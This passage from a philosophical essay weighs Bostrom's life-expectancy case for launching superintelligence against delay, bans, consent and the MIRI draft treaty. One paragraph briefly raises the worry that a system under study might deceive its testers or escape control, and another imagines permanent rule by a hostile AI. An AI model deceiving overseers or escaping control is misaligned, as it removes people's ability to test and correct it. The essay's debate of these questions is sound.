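(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 percent.

At a risk of exactly 97 percent, a person would have a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, for an average of 42.

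The general rule also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*0 be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*1 the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let *q*0 and *q*1 be the value of a year of life before and after. If the yearly risk never changes, average remaining life is 1 divided by that risk, so not launching is worth *q*0/*m*0 and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*1/*m*1. Launching is better if

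*x* < 1 − (*q*0 × *m*1)/(*q*1 × *m*0).

With *m*0 at 1/40, *m*1 at 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, the limit is again 97 percent. If life is twice as good after the launch, the limit rises to 98.6 percent.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence fails to stop aging. If it adds only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, launching increases life expectancy only when the risk is below 33 percent. If life also becomes twice as good, launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy only when the risk is below 67 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on the prediction that superintelligence would stop aging.

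### When waiting makes the launch safer

The rule compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer, which lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points, to 18 percent. During that year, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying of something else. A fifth of those people would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting causes the deaths of about 2 percent of people, which roughly cancels the benefit of the lower risk. In general, launching at once is best if the risk is below (*m*0 − *m*1)/(*m*0 + *r*), where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Here *r* is about 0.105, and the break-even point is 19 percent.

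Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

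The best delay is short when safety research is very slow, because people die waiting while the risk barely falls. It is also short when research is very fast, because little time is needed, and it is longer in between. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay in the model is 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during that time, but the risk would fall to 19 percent. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 50 percent to about 64 percent.

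The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A yearly risk of 1 in 40 for each of 8 billion people means 200 million deaths a year, or almost 550,000 a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom starts from. This is because he gives everyone the same yearly risk, although most deaths occur among the old, who are a minority of the population. The true death rate is about 0.8 percent a year. Using that rate lowers the break-even risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, it raises the best delay from eight months to roughly nine years, even allowing for the aging of today's population. The deaths still matter after this correction, since 62 million people would die before the launch if it were delayed by a year.

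Bostrom's more elaborate models have two stages. In the first, no one has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, so safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. In the second, developers have the real system, and researchers can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress at first. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk in that scenario is 20 percent when the system becomes available, the best pause is 1.3 years, and if it is 80 percent, 6.3 years. Bostrom advises developers to hurry to build the system and then pause before putting it to full use ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

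Somebody has to be able to pause at that moment, and competition makes this difficult. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that the leader is only a few months ahead. A company that stopped alone for 1.3 years would be overtaken long before its pause ended. The system would also have to remain under control while researchers studied it. If it could deceive its testers or escape, as Häggström fears, the most dangerous period would begin before the launch.

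### Years that count for less

Under Bostrom's simplest rule, a year of life 900 years from now is worth as much as next year. Economists often discount the future, giving each later year slightly less weight. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years at full weight, and 1,400 are worth about 33. Launching is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent.

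People may also value each additional year less when they already expect many. Ten more years may matter far less to someone who would otherwise die at 1,390 than to someone who would otherwise die at 30. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, this lowers the limit only from 97 to 93 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, it lowers the limit to about 35 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 61 percent.

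The figure of 0.74 probably does not describe how people would choose when their whole lives are at stake. Someone with 40 years left who valued life in this way would accept a coin toss between dying immediately and living another 103 years. Many people would surely refuse. Health economists estimate such figures from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has had to choose between a normal life and one lasting a thousand years.

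A person might also think that no future, however long or pleasant, could be worth more than twice the life she already expects. If so, she should refuse any risk above 50 percent. The same limit applies to payments for taking risks.

Bostrom discusses an extreme version of this attitude, the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that is not much better. He suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that very old people value their lives. But it also implies that excellent health would make a year at most about 9 percent better for most of these patients, which counts against assuming that better health would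 make life after the launch twice as good.

### Wealth is a weaker reason than long life

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner who wants to maximize total well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The longer it runs, the richer people become if they survive.

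Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, running the AI is worthwhile at first. But this multiple rises as people get richer, because additional consumption improves their lives less, and because their lives are better, so they lose more by dying.

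How fast the multiple rises depends on how quickly the benefit of additional consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a total extinction risk of 33 percent and making the survivors about 55 times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4.4 percent. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, but the acceptable risk is more than seven times higher under the first.

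The result changes again if AI also reduces death rates. Bostrom reports that Jones's planner should then accept a much greater risk. People can have more money than they can use, but far fewer would say they have more healthy years than they can use. Bostrom's argument is therefore more persuasive than an argument for speed based on growth alone.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a probability of extinction a planner would accept in order to build AI that transforms the economy. Under some assumptions about growth and discounting, total future well-being is infinite even without such AI, so the planner should refuse even the smallest risk of extinction. A limit of zero is as extreme as one of 97 percent and depends just as heavily on the value assigned to the distant future, so someone who distrusts one figure has good reason to distrust the other.

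### Other routes to a longer life

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Critics object that medicine might slow aging without superintelligence, perhaps with help from weaker and safer AI. Some add that dying people could have their bodies frozen in the hope that doctors will someday revive them.

Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, because most of them could expect to live that long. In the scenario with rapid early testing and a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary medicine reduced the yearly risk of death to the level he expects from superintelligence.

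But he does not estimate how likely such progress is, and his main results assume none. This omission is serious because even a modest chance of a breakthrough would make waiting more attractive. If ordinary medicine gave people 200 years instead of 40, a 50 percent risk that fell by a tenth each year would justify a delay of about 24 years, compared with 9.4 years in his table. In reply to critics, Bostrom has said that progress against aging has been slow and that few people choose to be frozen even though the technology may already work. Slow past progress is some evidence against a breakthrough, but it is weaker evidence in an argument that expects AI to transform medicine. If today's AI models speed up research on aging, they reduce the need for more dangerous ones.

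The calculation also leaves out some bad outcomes. In the simple rule, superintelligence either kills everyone or gives them long, healthy lives. It might instead leave people alive under the permanent control of a hostile AI or a cruel dictator, who could use the same life-extending medicine to prolong their suffering. If a fate like that is worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than any of Bostrom's figures.

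### Killing 97 percent to save 3 percent

Even a correct calculation of life expectancy would not show that the gamble was permissible. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. One critic used this to construct a case in which a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of humanity, chosen at random, and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average is still 42 years, so by the simple rule this is better than leaving everyone with 40. But it would kill about 7.8 billion people to give 240 million very long lives, and almost everyone would consider that monstrous.

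The critic adds that Bostrom's gamble may be even worse than the alternative, because a failed launch would leave nobody, while the alternative would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. People who share Parfit's view that a war killing everyone is far worse than one killing 99 percent should agree.

Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The rule shows only that, on the stated assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It leaves out much that matters, including how the gains and losses are distributed. He says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when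 everyone had an equal chance.

The clarification is fair, and it removes the most alarming reading of the paper. It also makes the paper much less useful to a developer, who needs to know whether taking the risk is permissible. The more careful models don't avoid the critic's objection, because the risk at the recommended launch date is often substantial. With discounting, diminishing value, and life twice as good after the launch, a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year is still 21 percent at the recommended date. A plan certain to kill that share of people would kill about 1.7 billion for the benefit of the rest.

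Bostrom reasonably appeals to unequal outcomes to distinguish the two plans. If everyone lives or dies together, nobody gains from another person's death. On the ex post view, the certain plan gives billions of people a complaint against those who benefited. That makes the shared gamble fairer, but fairness among the passengers would not give Häggström's taxi driver permission to jump the drawbridge. Whether a launch merely lets technology progress is even harder to settle, because it depends on whether those who delay are doing harm to the people who die as a result.

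### A person with 60 years left and one with eight

Averages also hide disagreements between people. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it succeeded. A young woman with 60 years left could have 80, so launching increases her life expectancy only if (1 − *x*) × 80 is more than 60, which means the risk *x* must be below 25 percent. An old man with eight years left could have 28, so he gains at any risk below about 71 percent.

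| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Launching adds to life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 8 | 28 | 71% |

At a risk of 50 percent, launching would lower the woman's life expectancy from 60 years to 40 and raise the man's from 8 to 14. If each cares only about their own life expectancy, she has no reason to agree to a launch and he has no reason to agree to a ban. Neither policy could therefore get unanimous hypothetical consent, so neither developers nor supporters of a ban can claim that everyone has reason to accept the risk or delay their policy would bring.

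They might agree if the risk were low enough. Even a newborn with 73 years left would gain from a launch, compared with never launching, if the risk were below about 21 percent. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Both figures are below the woman's limit of 25 percent. But they would all agree only if everyone received the 20 years. Someone who expects never to afford the treatment expects no extra years from it, so any risk would be too high for that person.

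People would also disagree about when to launch. Suppose success would bring the full 1,400 years, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula implies that the man with eight years left should want to launch immediately, while the woman with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. The man would have about an 80 percent chance of being dead by then. No launch date is best for both, even though both would rather launch today than never.

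Bostrom recognizes this conflict. Other things equal, he writes, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favor an earlier launch. He also says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

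The woman could answer that she is worse off than the man in one important respect, since he has already had a long life and she has not. Bostrom doubts that years already lived should count against anyone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive the only dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old just because she has lived fewer years. But in his example both would otherwise die at the same age. If the woman dies in a failed launch at 25 and the man would have died at 88 without a launch, their lifespans are very unequal, so the example doesn't defeat her complaint.

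The woman and man would still disagree even if we tried to restore agreement by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own age, health or income. As with Rawls and Harsanyi, the answer would depend mostly on the imagined person's attitude to risk.

### The patient has to sign

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent", an omission he finds shockingly elitist. The surgery comparison makes the omission conspicuous, because a surgeon who could multiply a patient's life expectancy by ten still may not operate if she refuses, even if her refusal is foolish. So if launching superintelligence is like surgery, ordinary medical rules seem to support a veto.

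Bostrom could reply that he was calculating what would benefit people, and that permission is a separate matter. He could also say that developing superintelligence would be like operating on everybody at once, so the young woman's refusal would deny the old man his operation too. That effect on him is a good reason to doubt that she has a veto, but it doesn't support letting the surgeon decide for both of them.

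Häggström again prefers majority consent to unanimity, and here he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring that consent would protect people better than a company's own calculation of their interests.

Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations, who were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely. He has since explained that he does not consider looking only at existing people a complete moral view, though it may be part of a better one. Häggström suspects that this caveat gives Bostrom a convenient way to disown the reckless conclusions that policymakers may draw. Studying one consideration at a time is normal in philosophy, but readers are likely to remember the surgery comparison longer than the fact that it considers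 only existing people.

People alive today may also care about future generations, so the restriction can misrepresent even their own interests. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who are not purely selfish can partly protect themselves against death by having children, but not against extinction. Bostrom thinks family ties roughly cancel out, because some grandparents want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while some grandchildren want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. But no similar opposing wish offsets the wish that somebody be left alive at all.

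Even moderate concern for later generations would lengthen the wait a lot. Suppose, as one critic did, that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

### What people say they want

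Häggström also objects that Bostrom's calculations do not describe what people prefer. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, he thinks she would not answer even 1 percent and would find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to reply that she is confused about her real interests, and he does not accept such paternalism for a gamble that could kill everyone.

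His prediction is a guess, and pollsters have mostly asked other questions, such as whether people fear AI or want governments to regulate it. The closest evidence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Fifty-eight percent called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22 percent called it a bad one. But 66 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, and 64 percent thought it should either never be developed or be developed only after somebody had confirmed that it was controllable and safe.

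People who set that condition have not named an acceptable probability, and some might accept a small remaining risk, but their answers are hard to read as consent to a launch at 20 percent. A lack of political concern is not consent either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters may rank other problems higher because they doubt the danger is near, or because they think they can do nothing about it.

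The Bryson Gillette survey also found that Americans who wanted to forbid superhuman AI or wait for proof of safety were older than average, while those who wanted to press ahead were younger. This is surprising given Bostrom's argument, since older people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Bostrom acknowledges that people may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about their grandchildren or misjudge their own interests, and any of these could explain the pattern. But a developer who claims to be hurrying for the sake of older people should know that many of them would rather wait.

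## The proposed ban on superintelligence: is withholding a benefit like imposing a risk?

Some people who would rather wait for superintelligence want the law to make everyone wait. A worldwide ban would leave sick people without a cure, just as Ana's refusal left Ben without his medicine on the island. Supporters of a ban therefore have to explain why blocking a cure is less serious than exposing people to a risk of extinction, or accept that it is no less serious.

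### Two conditions for lifting a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories range from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

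Russell signed too, and described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the condition about scientists, which puts a burden of proof on developers. The condition about the public is more demanding, because voters could withhold their support from a system that scientists considered perfectly safe, for instance out of fear for their jobs. This gives the public a collective veto, but one objector could not keep the prohibition in place once most people had accepted superintelligence.

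The Statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed or who decides whether scientists have reached a consensus. Its scope is also uncertain, because definitions of superintelligence differ. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A law based on Hardin's definition would apply at an earlier stage of AI development and block more systems.

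### What the draft agreement would forbid

A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model.

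| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approved methods only, with the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology |

The upper limit is a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the ban would begin far below superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

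Countries would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, in a facility open to inspectors. Someone secretly using a cluster just within that limit would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

The agreement would also forbid some research, including work on better ways of training general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough that nobody would monitor its training. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

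Each government would punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they worked. The coalition would normally first sanction a country that pursued superintelligence. As a last resort, members could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers, even if it had never signed the agreement. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

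The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades, and they suggest lifting it only after researchers have built a record of solving alignment problems over several years. They concede that the world would lose some beneficial AI in the meantime.

### "I still died"

The technology investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known accusation against such proposals in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die whom the missing AI could have saved "is a form of murder", according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Another writer, also in Fortune (2023), asked about the lives that AI could end.

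"Murder" is the wrong word, since a murderer means to kill or seriously injure someone, and a legislator who slows AI down for safety's sake is trying to prevent deaths. If causing unintended deaths counts as murder, the accusation applies at least as strongly to AI companies, since a 10 percent risk of extinction amounts to 800 million deaths on average. But the claim that delay leads to deaths may well be true, even if "murder" is the wrong word for it.

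Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to progress faster, defends that claim more carefully. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), he accepts a year's delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one, because nearly a billion people would die in that time. That figure is too high. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, some of whom no medicine could have saved. His conclusion still holds, because lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

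Barnett also thinks delay would do little to make AI safer. Aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. This argument works well for failures that people survive and can study, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but it would not work for a system whose first serious failure killed everyone.

His other argument is that the same abilities make AI dangerous and useful. Yudkowsky has described AI that kills everyone with molecular machines more sophisticated than living cells, which could presumably also cure aging. Anyone who takes that danger seriously will find it hard to dismiss the benefits as fantasy. The argument doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely, because a system able to cure people might not be inclined to.

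Supporters of a ban often say that patients need better medical AI, which would remain legal, rather than superintelligence. Barnett doubts that medical AI would be enough. He points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose AI agents to speed up all of these industries together, and he thinks nobody can make such agents safe without making them less useful. If he is right, the AI exempted by the draft agreement would save only some of the people superintelligence could save.

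Barnett rejects the distinction between deaths from AI as a harm and lost cures as a forgone benefit. Writing as MatthewJBar in an online discussion, he said that anyone who stopped a cure for his cancer would have harmed him, whatever they called it, because "I still died".

### The rope and the net

Most people, and many philosophers, think harming someone is worse than failing to help. Pushing a man off a pier is much worse than seeing him drowning and not throwing him a rope. If a ban were like not throwing the rope, its supporters would have an easy answer to Barnett.

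But a ban stops other people from helping. Suppose a passerby cuts a rescuer's rope while the man is climbing it. She didn't put him in the water, but she has done much more than fail to help him.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan studied cases of this kind in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). In one, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net beneath him. McMahan says that the man's enemy kills him if he pulls the net away, but that the firefighter only lets him die if he moves the net to catch two other people who have jumped. The net may move the same way each time, but the firefighter is withdrawing help that he himself was giving.

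This point seems to count against a ban. A company that chose to abandon superintelligence could claim the firefighter's excuse, but a government that banned it could not, because the government would be stopping help that companies wanted to give. The people who would have been cured therefore have a stronger complaint against the government than against the company.

A ban also differs from the enemy's act because the net does not exist yet, so a ban is closer to stopping someone from inventing nets. In the discussion with Barnett, a critic pointed out that patients cannot sue a scientist who retires a year before she would have found their cure, or an agency that refuses to fund her. The critic thought even forcing her to retire would wrong only her. Barnett compared a ban to holding a gun to a surgeon's head, which plainly harms the patient on the table.

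Neither comparison is quite right. The surgeon has agreed to treat a particular patient and probably knows how, none of which is true of a company trying to build superintelligence. But whether patients can sue is a poor guide to whether they have been wronged, since courts turn people away for many other reasons, as they did Pauling. A dictator who burns down a laboratory because he wants his people to stay sick wrongs them even if the scientists were still years from a cure. A ban belongs in the category of preventing people from being saved, which the philosopher Matthew Hanser argued in a 1999 paper is distinct from both killing and letting die.

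The dictator's case is easy because of his motive, but supporters of a ban have a very different motive. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1985), Philippa Foot imagines rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. Someone is trapped on the only road, and the rescuers can get through in time only by running him over. Foot thinks they must not. A bystander who blocked their jeep would prevent the rescue, but he would not wrong the five, because they had no right to be saved in that way.

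To show that a ban wrongs patients, Barnett therefore has to show not only that it blocks their rescue but also that the companies are morally permitted to attempt it, which is the question in dispute. Supporters of a ban have to show that the companies are not permitted to attempt it. If launching superintelligence would be permissible, a ban would be like blocking a rescue jeep on an empty road.

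AI companies would not be certain to kill anyone, so a closer case is a lifeboat with a faulty engine. A hundred people are drowning, and a thousand are on the beach. If the crew launches the boat, there is a 10 percent chance that it explodes and kills everybody. Otherwise, it saves all hundred. On average, launching kills 100 people on the beach and saves 90 in the water. Many would think a lifeguard could hold the boat back, even if 120 were drowning and launching would, on average, save more people than it killed. With 900 in the water, holding it back would be much harder to defend. Someone who changes their answer somewhere between 120 and 900 thinks that causing deaths is worse than preventing rescues, but not infinitely worse.

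With superintelligence, as Bostrom emphasizes, the people on the beach also need rescuing, because everyone is going to die of something. Some of them would gladly take the risk and could hardly complain if the boat exploded. But the crew cannot launch it without also endangering people who have not agreed.

### What patients can claim

People have a claim on everyone else not to kill them, but it is much less clear that they have a claim on anyone to invent a cure. If every AI company closed tomorrow because its owners preferred to farm, the sick would be unlucky, but the owners would not have broken any duty to them. A person killed by AI therefore loses something she had a right to, which is not true of a person who dies for lack of a medicine nobody invented.

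Supporters of AI can avoid this objection by claiming only that nobody may stop people who are willing to try to invent the cure, not that anyone must invent it. That is also a claim to be left alone, and most people accept something like it. For example, a government that forbade a willing doctor to treat a willing patient would need a good reason.

The law gives such claims limited weight, even when patients are dying. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit, which had also turned Pauling away, held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to unapproved drugs. In 2018 Congress gave some of them a way to try such drugs. But those patients were asking to risk mainly their own lives. Someone may reasonably insist on taking a drug that has a 10 percent chance of killing him, but he has no similar claim that his neighbors accept a factory that has a 10 percent chance of poisoning the whole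 town, even if only that factory can make his drug.

So a claim to be left alone becomes weaker as the help it protects becomes more dangerous to others. At a 10 percent risk of extinction, the claim would have almost no force. Barnett thinks the risk is very low, and if it were one in a billion, the sick would have nearly the same complaint against a ban as against a law that closed their hospital. His more general view that the law should presume in favor of liberty doesn't settle the matter either, because people who do not want AI companies to endanger them are also asking to be left alone.

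A ban would directly restrict the freedom of one group, the engineers and scientists who develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. These people would lose some of their privacy and the right to do their work. Money can compensate them for most of this loss. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues mention a center founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful research.

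The sick are harder to compensate, because a government cannot pay people who have died waiting. But it could spend much more on ordinary medicine and on medical AI that remained legal. That could matter a lot, since in Bostrom's models waiting does far less harm if medicine slows aging in the meantime. Patients would have a much stronger complaint against a government that banned superintelligence and then cut its medical research budget.

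### Which mistake can people undo?

The most popular argument for waiting is probably that governments can lift a mistaken ban, but human extinction is permanent.

The argument that a mistaken ban can be reversed is about humanity as a whole. The 620 million people who die during a ten-year delay can no more be brought back than people killed by AI. A man with eight years to live would die before a ten-year ban ended, so only other people would benefit from lifting it.

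A delay does preserve the chance to learn and choose again. If researchers discover after five years that superintelligence would be safe, everyone still alive can have it, whereas a fatal launch would leave no one to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to wait if new information is coming and people will act on it, but both conditions are doubtful.

Under the draft agreement, researchers would study alignment on models no more capable than the ones they already had. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers can test the real system. If he is right, a ban might prevent scientists from ever reaching the consensus that would end it. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one. They add that once it exists, governments would need more intrusive controls, because they would have to police how people use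 it as well as how they train new models.

A temporary ban might also last indefinitely because nobody ever wants to end it today. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain her hesitation only if she discounted the future by about 50 percent a minute. A government could likewise agree every year that superintelligence should come soon, but not this year. The ban could persist even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to want to wait a few decades, a new group with the same preference will have replaced them by the time the wait is over.

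The rules of the draft agreement increase this danger. Its members can discuss lifting the ban at review conferences every three years, but the agreement can be changed only if the United States and China both agree. Either government could therefore keep the ban in place forever, which is Rae's complaint about unanimity rules applied to the whole world. Having the ban expire after, say, five years unless its members renew it would favor opponents of the ban, because one government could end it by refusing to renew it. A compromise would be to let a larger council renew or lift the ban by the same majority.

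### Risks that a ban would create

A ban might fail at its purpose. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. Some countries might cheat, or the work might move to less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security could move it into the military. Enforcing the ban might require a system of control that turned into a dictatorship. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI abilities could jump suddenly when it ended, with no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. While the ban lasted, the world would also remain exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might have reduced.

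If supporters of a ban expose people to these dangers, they may be doing what they accuse the AI companies of doing. Enforcement is the clearest example. A government that bombs a data center endangers the technicians inside and the people who live nearby. If the country it attacks has nuclear weapons, the bombing could also start a war that threatens nearly everyone. The government would be imposing a grave risk, in the full sense, on people who had not accepted it, many of whom had nothing to do with AI.

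The coalition could say that it was defending everyone, like the bystander who uses force against Smith's gunman. But a bystander who shoots at the gunman still has to consider who is standing behind the gunman, and he needs good evidence that the revolver may be loaded. A coalition would need similarly good evidence before attacking, and the draft agreement allows attacks only when they are necessary, proportionate and supported by credible evidence.

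If governments enforcing a ban spied on people or repressed them politically, they would also be imposing harm, not only withholding a benefit. Scher and colleagues accept that the powers they propose could be abused, but think the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Carlsmith's objection to giving any company such power supports their view. But people whom a government spied on in the name of preventing a larger tyranny would still be harmed, so limits on the inspectors' powers are an essential part of any ban.

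Secret projects are different because the people who run them choose to break the law. If a drug ban leads dealers to sell a contaminated version, the dealers poison their customers. Legislators who could have foreseen this and did nothing about it share some of the blame, but they have not poisoned anyone. Similarly, a developer who built superintelligence in secret would be imposing the risk, and the governments whose ban led him to hide the work would be partly responsible for making that risk worse.

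A sudden jump after the ban would also depend on other people's choices, since somebody would have to decide to use all the accumulated computing power at once. The draft agreement tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms and chips. But officials would have to watch scientists as well as machines to enforce those restrictions, so strengthening the ban against a sudden jump would also expand the system of control.

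Dangers that AI might have reduced, such as a pandemic, do not belong on this list of imposed risks. If a natural disease kills people whom superintelligence would have saved, the ban has blocked their rescue. Barnett has already made that complaint, so adding it to the list would count the same deaths twice.

The dangers and benefits of a pause depend on its type. A leading company that slows down until its rivals catch up coerces nobody, and its pause ends automatically, but it may gain only a few months. Bostrom also sees some promise in a limited agreement under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers stood idle. This agreement would create fewer of the dangers on his list than a permanent worldwide ban, but it would also give researchers less time.

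### How much a blocked rescue counts

It is hard to deny the symmetry reply's point that people who block AI may cause others to die, and it would be wrong to give those lives no weight. A ban by governments would prevent willing people from helping, and it would apply to everybody, so a patient could not escape it by moving abroad. Governments owe her a justification, just as AI companies owe one to the people they endanger.

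The two complaints may still differ in weight. The lifeboat case suggests that causing a death counts for more than preventing a rescue. It also matters that nobody owes the sick an uninvented cure, and that their claim to be left alone does not entitle others to endanger the whole world on their behalf. How much more weight to give to causing a death is a matter of judgment, but the effect of any chosen weight is easy to calculate.

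The following table shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, if 62 million people die each year and only people now alive count. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths from the first day, which exaggerates the harm of waiting.

| Length of the delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction needed if all deaths count equally | Reduction needed if a death from AI counts five times as much |
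|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points | 0.16 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.8 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| 30 years | 1.9 billion | 23 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points |

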